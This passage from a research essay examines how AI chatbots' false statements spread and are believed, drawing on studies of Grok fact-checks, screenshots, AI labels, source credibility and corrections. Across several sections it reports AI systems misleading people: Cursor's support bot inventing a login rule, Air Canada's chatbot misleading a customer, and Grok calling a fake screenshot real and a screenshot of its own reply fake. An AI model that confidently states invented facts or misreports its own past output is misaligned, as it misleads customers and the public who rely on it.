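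Community Notes have a different limitation, because X doesn't display notes confirming that a post is accurate, however helpful raters find them. Readers saw none of the 2,981 such notes that contributors wrote on the queried posts. Grok can confirm posts as well as deny them, and it rated 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict as true. This matters when people doubt a correction. If Cursor's co-founder had posted his denial of the login rule on X and customers hadn't believed it, a reply from Grok could have publicly supported him in a way that a Community Note could not.

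### The false posts that Grok corrects

People mostly call on the bots to check somebody else's claim, so a fair count includes their correct verdicts as well as their mistakes. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok rated about 9,250 posts false, and about 8,600 of those had no Community Note displayed. If the second model's 80% agreement with Grok is close to Grok's real accuracy, Grok correctly rejected roughly 6,900 false posts that had no note displayed. On the same assumption, it wrongly rejected about 1,900 true posts and wrongly confirmed about 1,500 false ones. Overall, it gave more than four right verdicts for each wrong one.

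The tally relies on one AI model to judge another, and the two may make the same mistakes because they search largely the same web. But Grok's accuracy would have to be much lower for its wrong verdicts to outnumber its right ones.

Some of the corrections relied on careful human work. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted how often Grok cited Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service that ASL19 runs, during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. By the ceasefire on 8 April, Grok had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages, about two thirds of them in the first two days. Many mentions concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab. Posts claimed that the footage came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan, but Factnameh had traced key footage to the school. ASL19 has an interest in the result,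 and a count of citations doesn't show how many answers were right. ASL19 also acknowledges that Grok sometimes failed to spot manipulated material. Still, a user writing in any of the 17 languages could get Factnameh's findings within minutes.

A correction from a bot may also draw less hostility. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) compared 50 corrections that people made through Grok with 50 that they wrote themselves. Personal attacks followed 72% of the self-written corrections and none of the Grok corrections. The sample is small and covers five topics. It includes only corrections of claims that independent fact-checkers had found false, so it can't show what happens when the bot corrects a true claim.

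Grok may also have drawn people away from Community Notes. According to Indicator, a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the three months before Grok's arrival to project participation in Community Notes without it. Requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection in the next three months. Three months is a short base for a projection, and a general decline in Community Notes may explain some of the drop. Renault and colleagues saw a similar fall in the number of proposed notes and say that their data can't show that Grok caused it. If Grok did draw people away, its answers, which very few people see, replaced some corrections that every later viewer of a post would have seen.

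### Few readers for each answer

Bobek and colleagues found that most of Grok's replies reach few people. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. About 80% of the requests were themselves replies to other posts, so the answers appear in threads that most people never open. Many people used Grok, but few used it often. Of its users, 76.8% called on it only once and 1.5% did so five times or more.

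The median reply had 44 views, so a typical answer reaches little more than the person who asked and some others in the same thread. But an answer under a very popular post can have a large audience, and the data come from the weeks after the launch, when many people were trying the bot out.

In the earlier example, 0.4% of viewers shared the screenshot of an invented rule. At that rate, the branching process implies that a false answer seen by 44 people would be shared 0.18 times on average, and about five in six such answers would never be shared. For an answer to be shared once on average, 2.3% of its viewers would have to share it, more than five times the rate in the example.

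A very large number of false answers can still mislead many people. If 100,000 of them had 44 views each, they would have 4.4 million views in total. One viral post with that many views would have a different effect because it would also carry social proof, which an answer without likes lacks. An informational cascade can hardly start among readers who don't see one another's reactions. These answers mislead people one at a time, as Air Canada's chatbot misled Jake Moffatt.

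False answers are also less likely to be corrected because few people see them. Community Notes contributors seldom write notes on replies. Of the 5,384 queried posts in Wack and Warren's data that were replies, only one had a displayed note. When somebody asks Grok about a post, its answer is a reply, so a wrong answer will probably stay up without a note.

The same figures weaken the case for using the bots to stop false claims. The roughly 6,900 correct rejections in the tally mostly informed the people who asked for them, while the false posts above them kept reaching everyone else. Displayed notes cover very few posts, but everyone who sees those posts afterwards also sees the note. Grok is therefore much better at answering people who doubt a rumour than at stopping it. Its errors usually don't spread far either, because its replies mostly reach the people who asked.

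A false answer can reach many more people if a user copies it from its thread into a new post. If 20,000 people see that post and 0.4% of them share it, the first round brings 80 shares. If each share then leads to 0.6 more on average, the total comes to about 200. The answer's wording is the same as when 44 people saw it. Users can also choose which answer to copy. DFRLab found that Grok gave conflicting verdicts on the same events, so a user with a point to prove may find one that supports it, and people who see the copy won't see the others.

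## Screenshots as evidence

Grok's replies on X are public posts, so anyone can link to them. A support bot answers in a private email or chat, so the customer has to copy the answer to show it to strangers. BrokenToasterOven quoted the email from "Sam", and Jake Moffatt kept a screenshot of his chat with Air Canada's bot. A screenshot is quick to make and easy to share, but it rarely includes everything a reader needs to judge the answer.

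### What cropping removes

People tend to crop a screenshot to the surprising part, which often removes the question. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to draft a notice for a company that limits devices, and it writes "Your subscription covers one device". Without the question, readers see an announcement instead of a draft. If the date is missing, an answer about an old rule looks current. Warnings that AI can make mistakes often sit at the edge of the window, where a crop removes them. Cursor began to label AI-written support replies after the Sam episode, but a customer who copies only the sentences about the rule leaves out the label.

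Context helps people judge news. In the preregistered experiments in *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news*, people were better at telling true stories from false ones when they could read the whole article instead of only the headline and opening lines. Information about the source also helped. But encouraging people to search online made them more likely to believe both true and false stories.

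The person who posts the screenshot usually adds a caption, which can change what readers remember. In *What to Believe*, Anspach and Carlson (2020) randomly assigned people to read a news article, its Facebook preview, or the preview with a comment that misstated the facts. Those who saw the comment tended to report its false claims, even though the preview contained the correct facts. If a bot gives a vague answer and the caption calls it a ban, many readers will probably remember a ban.

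### Asking the bot again

A screenshot can be genuine even if the answer in it is false. People seldom need to make this distinction when a company states its own rules, because a company makes a rule by announcing it. But when a company's bot makes up a rule, a real email from the company's address proves only that the bot wrote the email.

Readers who doubt the picture may ask the bot the same question, but this is a weak test because the answer can vary. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and its reply also depends on the customer's earlier messages, which readers can't see. Suppose a bot gives an invented rule to one customer in five. If three sceptics each ask once, there is a 51% chance that none of them gets the rule. If they first thought the picture equally likely to be real or fake, their three failures should lower the chance that it is real from 50% to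 only 34%, even assuming the bot never gives the rule if the picture is fake. A sceptic who does get the invented rule may wrongly conclude that the rule exists.

When a company quickly corrects an AI's answer, it protects later customers but makes recordings of the original answer even harder to verify, and real ones can look fake. Lead Stories' *Video With Alexa Answer Is Not Proof of Chemtrails Conspiracy Theory* (2024) examines an Instagram video in which Amazon's voice assistant appears to support the theory that aircraft spray harmful substances. The fact-checkers couldn't get Alexa to repeat the answer. Only Amazon could confirm that the recording was authentic, and it had already changed the answer.

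Grok has called a fake screenshot probably real and a real one fake. In June 2025 a user on X posted a screenshot of a supposed post by Elon Musk and said that Musk had deleted it. Grok replied that the post had probably existed, since writing and deleting it would fit Musk's habits. Lead Stories' *Musk Did Not Post Just Like I Took Your Wife* (2025) reports that the post was fake. A month later, Grok wrote a reply about Musk in the first person, as if it were Musk. The reply went viral and disappeared almost a day later. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* reports that Grok then called a screenshot of it fake. A language model has no access to what it told other people unless the surrounding software gives it a record, so Grok may have been guessing both times.

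### Looking for the original

Posts on X should be much easier to check than private chats because each has a public address. In *Web Archives for Verifying Attribution in Twitter Screenshots*, Zaki, Nelson and Weigle (2025) tested whether software could use the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, to find the original posts shown in screenshots. The archive matters most for deleted posts, since an ordinary search can usually find the others.

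The software reads the author's handle, the time and the text from the screenshot. The screenshot doesn't include the post's address, but the address contains a number that encodes the posting time, so the time in the screenshot narrows the search. That time is local to whoever took the screenshot, and time zones differ by up to 26 hours, so the software allows 26 hours either way. For one deleted post by the American politician Pam Keith, this cut 16,950 archived pages to 179 candidates. The software then accepts a candidate as a match if at least 80% of the text overlaps.

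The archive had copies for only 69 of the 1,571 screenshots tested. The method found 64 of them and made no false matches. Another five archived pages wouldn't load, and the archive had nothing for the remaining 1,497. A missing copy doesn't show that a screenshot is fake, because the archive saves only some posts. The method's matches are therefore reliable, but it usually can't show whether a screenshot is genuine.

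Zaki and colleagues also collected 400 screenshots shared on Twitter. They classed 272 as real and 69 as fake, and couldn't decide about the other 59. A support chat would be harder to classify because it has no public address and no archive saves it. The company's logs may be the only record independent of the screenshot.

Screenshots are also easy to fake. A website called Tweetgen lets anyone fill in the name, text and like count of a fake post, and MakeUseOf's *Why You Shouldn't Trust AI Chatbot Conversation Screenshots* shows a real and a fake ChatGPT conversation side by side. A company could therefore plausibly dismiss a genuine screenshot as fake. Moffatt's screenshot was useful partly because an Air Canada employee accepted that the bot had misled him.

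### Copies the author can't correct

Someone who writes a post can correct or delete it, but not the screenshots other people have taken of it. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (Zaki, Nelson and Weigle, 2026) describes this as a transfer of custody from the author to a reader. In 2022 the news presenter Yalda Hakim mistakenly announced the death of Queen Elizabeth II. She apologised and deleted the post, but people were already sharing screenshots of it.

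The paper gives six reasons people share screenshots: to move posts between platforms, keep evidence in case the author deletes a post, combine several posts, make jokes, add marks or comments, and discuss a post without giving its author more attention. The researchers chose their examples, many about Taylor Swift or pineapple on pizza, and didn't survey anyone, so they can't say which reason is most common. The examples are all social media posts, but moving, preserving and annotating would apply equally to a bot's answer.

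Jokes can lose their context in the same way. During the Microsoft outage of July 2024, people shared a made-up post in which Southwest Airlines seemed to gloat. Readers who knew about the airline's outdated computers could recognise the joke, but others might have thought the post was real. A chatbot answer that a person made up could also mislead people.

Screenshots also make spread harder to measure from platform data. X links a repost to the original, but a new post containing a screenshot starts a separate reshare cascade. Suppose each share leads on average to 0.6 reposts and 0.5 new posts of the screenshot. The true reproduction number is 1.1, so the claim can keep growing, but a researcher who counts only reposts would get 0.6 and conclude that it is dying out.

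### Real pictures in misleading stories

*Screenshot News Within Italian Fringe Telegram Channels* (Zurovac, 2025) describes how an accurate screenshot can support a misleading story. Zurovac chose seven channels for their themes and popularity and analysed 200 items they posted between May 2024 and May 2025. The channels shared conspiracy theories, anti-vaccine claims and pro-Russian narratives, but they rarely took screenshots of well-known fake news sites. They mostly used mainstream news and statements by public figures, along with obscure official documents. They typically cropped news stories to the headline, main picture and first paragraph, with no link to the rest.

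A post from December 2024, captioned "before and after the cure", put five screenshots in a row: two old posts by the politician Matteo Salvini about reducing traffic fines, two news items about European road safety plans, and a report on fines under the tougher Highway Code that he later promoted as transport minister. The arrangement implied that the European Union had made Salvini change his mind, but the screenshots showed only the order of events.

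Zurovac argues that screenshots in these channels get their authority mainly from the person who selects them and from a story the group already shares. Readers of the Cursor thread also shared a story, since they had been logged out themselves. But unlike people who run Telegram channels, who choose screenshots to suit an argument, a puzzled customer may post the only answer he has.

A screenshot's appearance may also make it more convincing. Zurovac notes that status bars and platform icons at the edges make a screenshot seem authentic. Inwood and Zappavigna (2024), in *The legitimation of screenshots as visual evidence in social media*, examined YouTube videos that spread falsehoods about the Notre-Dame fire and the Momo Challenge, an internet hoax. They identified seven forms of screenshot and argue that the pictures and voiceovers together create "technological authority". The name on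 a message can matter too. Vaccari and colleagues (2025), in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, found that falsely crediting disinformation to BBC News made it more credible. Zurovac, Inwood and Zappavigna studied what people posted, not how viewers reacted, so their work explains how people use screenshots as proof but not how often the screenshots convince viewers.

### The first ChatGPT screenshots

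People began posting screenshots of AI answers soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023) collected English-language tweets up to 26 March 2023, less than four months after its release. Their software identified ChatGPT screenshots by the background colours of the question and answer areas and extracted 93,623 questions. The largest groups were questions about Covid vaccines (650) and requests for rap lyrics (637). The ten largest groups together made up only about 5% of the total.

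Playful uses tended to come with positive comments, and fabrication did not emerge as a major theme in the tweets. These findings don't show how many of the pictured answers were false, because the researchers extracted the questions and not the replies. They also don't show how often people crop out the question, because the software needed both background colours to recognise a screenshot and would have missed most pictures of an answer alone.

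### Do screenshots make a claim spread faster?

Most of this research is qualitative or descriptive, and no published experiment appears to compare a screenshot with a link or plain text, so the idea that screenshots speed the spread is plausible but unmeasured. Readers can take in a screenshot without clicking, and it is easy to share across platforms. Facebook, for example, shows little more than a web address when someone links to a post on X. But a screenshot of a public post doesn't pass on the original's likes and reposts, so the new post needs its own to provide social proof. Some readers may also distrust screenshots because they know how easy they are to fake.

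Platform data alone can't show whether screenshots make an AI agent's answers spread further. People probably screenshot the answers they find most striking, and those answers might have spread just as far as text.

Dumitrescu and Ross (2020) ran the closest experiment in *Embedding, quoting, or paraphrasing*. They gave 275 Republicans and 210 Democrats one of three versions of a news article that included three of Donald Trump's tweets. One version showed the tweets as they look on Twitter, with his photo and the number of likes, another quoted them as plain text, and the third paraphrased them. The format had no significant direct effect on either party's ratings of Trump.

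Among Republicans, his estimated warmth rating was 1.57 points higher on a 0-to-10 scale with embedded tweets than with paraphrases, in a model that traced the effect through hope and pride. The plain averages differed by only about 0.2 points, so that result depends heavily on the model. Republicans trusted the article least when it quoted the tweets as plain text, while Democrats thought it more factual with paraphrases than with embedded tweets. The look of the original seems to matter, but its effect varies among readers. The researchers didn't measure sharing, and an embedded tweet still links to its source, unlike a screenshot.

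A direct test could use a fictional company whose support bot invents a rule. Participants would see the bot's answer in one of four forms, chosen at random: a tightly cropped screenshot, a fuller screenshot with the question, date and AI label, the same information as plain text, or a link to the conversation. The caption and the number of likes would stay the same. Comparing the two screenshots would show the effect of cropping, and comparing the fuller one with the text would show the effect of the picture. Other participants would see a true rule in the same four forms, to show whether a format makes people worse at telling true rules from false ones or more willing to believe any rule. The researchers would record who believed the rule, who would share it and who tried to check it.

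If 20% of people said they would share the text and 25% said they would share the screenshot, a test with about 1,100 participants for each version would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But people don't always do what they say in a survey, and real sharing is much rarer. If 0.4% of viewers shared the text and 0.6% shared the screenshot, the same test would need nearly 20,000 viewers for each version, which would be much easier for a platform to arrange than for a university.

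## Experiments on why people believe and share AI statements

People who see an AI agent's statement only in a screenshot may believe it partly because of its wording. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao distinguishes how AI systems produce hallucinations (supply) from how people interpret and react to them (demand). On the demand side, Shao suggests that fluency, coherence and an authoritative tone could make fabrications credible, but calls this persuasiveness "speculative" and asks researchers to test it.

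Discussions of why people believe AI statements often merge three claims: that readers believe AI text more than human text, confident text more than hedged text, and institutional text more than anonymous text. The Cursor email isn't enough to test each claim separately, because a language model wrote it, it sounded certain, and it came from the company's support address. Experiments can separate the claims by changing one property at a time, but almost none have used a statement that an AI agent made up by itself.

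### Confidence, length and conversation

The claim about confident wording has the most direct support. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 Americans judged answers from three older models: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Each participant read answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

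In the first experiment, 122 participants saw the models' default explanations and could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, a participant rated the right one higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probability each model assigned internally to its own answer was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities could therefore have helped readers decide which answers to doubt, but the explanations didn't convey them.

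Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This result depends partly on the choice of questions. The researchers spread them evenly over the models' levels of confidence, and the models got only 50% to 55% of the multiple-choice ones right. People used to asking chatbots easier questions would look too trusting on this set. But the selection doesn't explain why participants found right and wrong answers so hard to tell apart.

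The second experiment, with the other 179 participants, varied the wording. The researchers instructed the models to say they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to give a long explanation, a short one or a bare statement of about nine words. Participants believed an answer more with each step up in certainty or length. The extra length didn't improve their judgement. They rated the right answer higher in 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, which is no real difference.

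Some of the hedged answers were also worse. One question concerned two carts that collide and stick together. When GPT-3.5 had to sound unsure, its answer included the objection that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible once they are stuck together. A reader who doubted that answer may have been reacting to the bad argument as much as to the hedge.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. Participants' ratings followed the models' accuracy more closely, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. They had little knowledge of their own to add, much like a customer who asks a support bot about a company's rules. They gave the same answer as the model in 82% of the multiple-choice responses, and when they chose a different one,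 they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

These figures suggest that the earlier example of an informational cascade was too optimistic in assuming that each reader's own evidence favored the right conclusion 70% of the time. If readers have only the text to judge by, and it leads them to the right conclusion 59% of the time, the chance of a wrong cascade rises from 15.5% to about 33%. Even 59% is probably too high, because judging a single answer is harder than picking the better of two.

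Shao also cites an early experiment on conversational form by Anderl and colleagues (2024). They presented the same information, some of it inaccurate, as a chat with an AI agent, speech from a voice assistant, or a static encyclopedia entry. People were better at noticing the errors in the static text. This may help explain why a customer believes a chatbot, but it explains less about why strangers believe the answer when they read it later, since a quoted email or a screenshot is also static text.

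### Readers who know that an AI wrote it

Researchers were comparing computer-written and human-written news long before ChatGPT. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* reports that some of these studies favoured the human texts, some favoured the automated ones and many found no difference. A meta-analysis found that any differences were small. Most of these studies used weather forecasts, earthquake bulletins and financial reports, which leave little room for a persuasive style.

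*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 4,976 people in total. In the first, participants saw 16 news stories, half of them true, each with either its original headline or one that ChatGPT had written from the full article. Participants who saw no labels rated the ChatGPT headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals on a six-point scale. The experiment doesn't show which feature of the writing caused the difference. Because people had written all the stories, including the false ones, the result is evidence about ChatGPT's style and not about false claims that an AI made up.

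Other participants saw some headlines labeled "Generated by Artificial Intelligence". The label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or ChatGPT had written it. A label reading "False" lowered them by 9.33 points, so participants evidently did not take "AI" to mean "false".

The second experiment, with another 3,000 participants, tested what people thought the label meant. The label reduced belief when it had no definition and when the definition said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. It did not reduce belief when the definition said that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft. By default, then, people assume that nobody supervised the AI, which is often wrong for a newspaper but fairly describes many support bots.

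A bot's style may therefore make readers slightly more likely to believe it if they don't know it is a bot, while an AI label may make them slightly less likely to. Sam, the Cursor bot, had the advantage of its style without the disadvantage of a label until the company's denial. Altay and Gilardi also cite an experiment in which an AI label made full news articles seem less trustworthy, but much less so when readers could see the list of sources the AI had used. Showing the sources may reassure people who would otherwise distrust the text.

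Newer studies of labels have had mixed results. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages moved readers' views by almost 10 percentage points on average, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*. Telling readers that an AI had written the messages made no significant difference. This may not contradict the headline result, because readers can weigh an argument about a policy without knowing who made it, while believing a headline means taking somebody's word for a fact, and an invented company rule is more like the headline.

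In an experiment by Teng Lin, a doctoral student in Beijing, 433 Chinese participants each rated eight health posts written by GPT-4, some of which carried a red warning that software had detected AI writing. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*, the warning made people trust true posts less and false posts more. It lowered the ratings of true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. One proposed explanation is that people think of machines as objective, which helps a false claim that sounds factual.

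Another possible explanation is that the label only made readers less sure of their first impressions. The posts had been chosen in a pretest, where people rated the true ones above 3.5 and the false ones between 1.5 and 2.5. Less certain readers would rate both kinds closer to the middle of the scale, which would look the same as trusting true posts less and false posts more. Under either explanation, the label made readers worse at telling the two apart.

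### The name on the message

Support bots speak in a company's name, and the closest experiment to this used a broadcaster's name. Vaccari and colleagues showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users a mock-up of a forwarded message about climate change or voter identification laws. The message was either true or false, and it carried either the BBC News logo with a link or no source.

The logo raised the message's average credibility by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, as if one participant in five had moved up a step, say from "not sure" to "probably true". The increase was about the same for true and false messages. True messages scored only 0.16 higher than false ones, so a false message with the logo scored slightly higher (1.89) than a true one without it (1.84).

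Truth had a small effect partly because of the messages used. The false climate message predicted that a natural solar cycle would cool the Earth by 2°C this century, while the true one predicted cooling of 0.1°C to 0.2°C. Few people could tell which figure was right without looking it up.

The logo also made participants less willing to ask the sender for more information, by about 0.24 points, and more inclined to say nothing. This could matter as much as the effect on belief, because people in a thread take longer to find out that a claim is false when nobody asks questions. Participants were slightly more willing to share a message with the logo, but that difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

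A company's name on a support email is probably more convincing than a BBC logo, because a company decides its own rules, whereas the BBC only reports on the climate. Readers who distrust a company may still believe the email, since a restriction that makes customers buy more subscriptions is the kind of rule they would expect from it. The email also really came from Cursor's support address, while the BBC had nothing to do with the WhatsApp messages.

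Vaccari and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which making a publisher's name more visible usually didn't change how plausible people found its headlines. It mattered only when a headline didn't fit the outlet's reputation, as when a reputable outlet published something misleading. An odd rule in an official email is a similar mismatch, so a source's name may matter most for the claims that most need checking. Names can also divide an audience, as in Renault and colleagues' experiment with Grok and Perplexity.

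Dividing each result by the length of its scale makes them roughly comparable:

| Change to the message | Change in rating, on a 0–100 scale | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A true headline in place of a false one | +26 (accuracy) | Altay and Gilardi |
| BBC News logo and link added | +5 (credibility) | Vaccari and colleagues |
| ChatGPT's headline in place of the original | +5 (accuracy) | Altay and Gilardi |
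| A true WhatsApp message in place of a false one | +4 (credibility) | Vaccari and colleagues |
| "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" label added | −3 (accuracy and sharing together) | Altay and Gilardi |
| "False" label added | −9 (accuracy and sharing together) | Altay and Gilardi |

The AI style, the AI label and the trusted name each moved ratings by about 3 to 5 points. The difference between true and false headlines was much larger, presumably because many of the false stories sounded wrong. The content of a bot's statement probably affects belief more than its presentation, at least when readers know enough to judge it. Most readers don't know enough to judge an invented login rule, so the small effects of style, label and name would matter more relative to content.

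### Sharing without believing

People's willingness to share a claim can differ from their belief in it. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, half the participants rated the accuracy of headlines and the other half rated how likely they would be to share them. Unlabelled true headlines scored 1.32 points higher than false ones for accuracy on the six-point scale, but 0.09 points lower for willingness to share. The ChatGPT headlines also gained in accuracy ratings but not significantly in willingness to share. If a support bot's fluent style works the same way, it makes a rule more believable without making people more willing to share it.

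Novelty and anger are more likely reasons for sharing. In their Twitter study, Vosoughi and colleagues suggested that false claims spread further partly because they are novel. The best-known evidence on anger comes from Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman's 2012 study of about 7,000 New York Times articles. Articles that provoked anger, anxiety or awe were more likely to reach the paper's most-emailed list, while sad ones were less likely.

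A rule that makes customers pay twice would annoy them whether a person or an AI wrote it, but rules that an AI makes up may be more annoying on average than real ones. Companies usually consider how customers will react before they announce a restriction, and they drop the worst ideas, but nobody does this for a rule that a bot makes up in the middle of a conversation.

Repetition mostly affects belief. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart, with some statements appearing each time. The students rated the repeated statements as more likely to be true with each session, even when they were false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Shao's argument about AI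 text relies on the same preference for easily processed information, which suggests that a fluent fabrication may seem a little familiar on first reading.

People have most reason to share a claim while it is new, but they find it easiest to believe after they have seen it several times. Early sharers may therefore doubt a claim that later readers accept. Repetition can happen quickly in a thread, because every commenter who complains about the rule also restates it. No experiment seems to have tested the effect of repeating an AI agent's fabrication, as opposed to an ordinary false statement.

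### One reader at a time

Nearly all these experiments test people alone. Participants in the label and logo experiments saw no comments from other readers, and Lin's posts had no likes or reposts. Such tests measure the belief a reader brings to a thread, but not what a community does with that belief.

A community can catch a false statement that most of its members would believe on their own. Suppose each of 20 readers independently has a 10% chance of knowing that a supposed rule is false. A lone reader would usually be fooled, but there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 knows and can tell the others. Communities can also magnify a small effect. In the cascade example, where each reader's own evidence is right 70% of the time, raising readers' trust in the source from 69% to 71% would be hard to detect in a survey but could decide what the whole thread concludes, while raising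 it from 50% to 55% might change nothing.

To measure this, researchers would have to randomly assign whole groups instead of individuals. In a 2006 experiment, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts sorted more than 14,000 people into "worlds" on a website where they could download unknown songs. People could see how often others in their own world had downloaded each song, and the same song did well in some worlds and poorly in others. A similar experiment could post an invented rule at the top of dozens of separate threads and put a company's name on it in half of them.

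The cascade model gives a rough estimate of the sample size needed. In the earlier example, a bot's statement raised the chance of a wrong verdict from 15.5% to about 41%. Detecting a difference that large with 80% probability would take about 45 threads of each kind. At 20 readers per thread, that is 1,800 people, fewer than Vaccari and colleagues recruited.

### Anger after an AI error comes to light

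Some Cursor customers got angrier once they learned that a bot had made up the rule, perhaps partly because people draw wider conclusions from an AI's mistake than from a person's. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested whether people generalize this way in 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 participants.

In one experiment, participants read about an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care had fallen from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, others that a person had. The first group then rated how likely a different algorithm was to miscalculate benefits in Kentucky, and the second group rated a different person. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Technology workers showed a similar gap in a related experiment, and people who scored well on a 16-question quiz about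 AI generalised from one algorithm to another as much as those who scored badly.

Longoni and colleagues attribute this to participants seeing algorithms as much more similar to one another than people are. When the researchers told participants that different states' algorithms had little in common, the gap nearly vanished (4.64 against 4.45). In another experiment, the gap disappeared when a person made the final decision with an algorithm's help.

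Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in four more experiments, reported in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*. They attribute it to the belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors. This explanation is compatible with the earlier one, but adds a reason why people don't expect AI to improve. A customer who thinks a bot can't learn won't expect it to correct a wrong rule next time, as they would expect a clerk to do.

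This could have hurt Cursor more than most companies, because its main product is an AI assistant. Cursor was accurate in blaming its support bot, but doing so showed customers that one of its AIs had confidently stated something false while they were trusting another with their code. If a new employee had made the same mistake, few customers would have doubted the editor. They would have had some reason to doubt it after the bot's mistake, because many companies now build their bots on models from the same few developers. An error by one bot is therefore better evidence about another bot than an error in one state's benefits software was about another state's software.

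However, Longoni and colleagues measured expected errors, not anger, and the evidence on anger is mixed. The Living Library lists "asymmetrical forgiveness", reacting more negatively to an algorithm's error than to a person's, among the reasons people avoid algorithms. But Longoni and colleagues cite research in which people felt less moral outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a person, and judged a brand less harshly when an algorithm had caused the harm. People may expect more errors from a machine but blame it less because it did not intend them. An experiment that told participants from the start that an algorithm was to blame would also not measure anger at a company for letting a bot pass as a member of staff.

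People's trust in an AI may also depend on the type of mistake it makes. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes a study in which people assumed that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI, and so read too much into an AI's failure at something humans find easy. A human clerk can easily read out a company's rules, so a bot that gets them wrong would seem incompetent, even if it were good at other things. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, by Anthis, Cha and colleagues, tested a related idea with 577 people who could use an AI to draw diagrams. Participants relied on the AI less as they saw more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce their reliance significantly more than errors on hard ones.

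## Which corrections work

A customer who accepts that a company's bot made a false statement may still be angry enough to leave. Most research on corrections measures belief, so it offers little help with that anger. It also deals almost entirely with claims that people made. No published experiment appears to have tested a correction of something an AI agent fabricated, so applying the laboratory and field results to an invented login rule means reasoning by analogy.

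### How much a correction changes belief

*Fact-Checking* (2020), a meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and colleagues, pools 30 studies of political fact-checks with 20,963 participants. The average effect was d = 0.29 (the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations). This means a randomly chosen person who had read a fact-check would hold a more accurate belief than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if fact-checks had no effect. Effects were weaker when a fact-check refuted only part of a claim, and participants' existing beliefs and ideology weakened them considerably.

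*How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) found a larger average effect across 65 attempts at correction. The equivalent of that 58% was about 78% for misinformation that researchers had invented for the experiment, but about 58% for false claims already circulating in the real world. A support bot's invented rule resembles the researchers' inventions in that nobody has held it as an opinion for years. But Cursor users could see the logouts on their own machines, while people in an experiment can't check a fictional event.

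Researchers disagree about whether corrections of false claims about science work, mostly because they define success differently. Suppose a false claim raises belief from 20 to 60 on a 100-point scale, and a correction lowers it to 40. The usual measure counts the 20 points the correction removed. A 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín, which some researchers cite as evidence that corrections don't work, subtracts the 20 points that remain, so this correction scores zero. *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2025) defends that measure but also reports the usual one, which gives d = 0.39. At that effect size, a random person who saw the correction would believe the false claim less than a random person who didn't about 61% of the time. This estimate may be too high, because studies in which the correction failed seem to be missing from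 the published literature.

The stricter measure is reasonable for a company whose customers are cancelling, because the company cares how many people still believe the rule after its denial. But a correction that halves the number of believers is still worth making.

Porter and Wood's *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021) reports the most encouraging results. They tested 22 fact-checks in simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks lowered false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Exposure to the false claims had raised belief in them by less than 0.07 points. That eightfold difference probably doesn't apply to support bots, because a personal email about your own account should be more convincing than a claim in a survey.

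### Why a false explanation outlives its correction

Psychologists usually study continued influence with a made-up news report, as *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes. Participants read about a warehouse fire. One group reads that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused it and later reads that they didn't. A second group reads about the liquids but not the correction, and a third reads about neither. Everyone then answers questions such as what could have caused the explosions. The first group usually relies on the liquids in its answers less than the second group does, but more than the third.

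Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction*, explain that a false claim can keep influencing people even when they can recall the correction. The claim stays in memory alongside the correction. One theory is that people never properly connect the two. Another is that the claim later comes to mind because it feels familiar, while remembering that it was false takes more effort.

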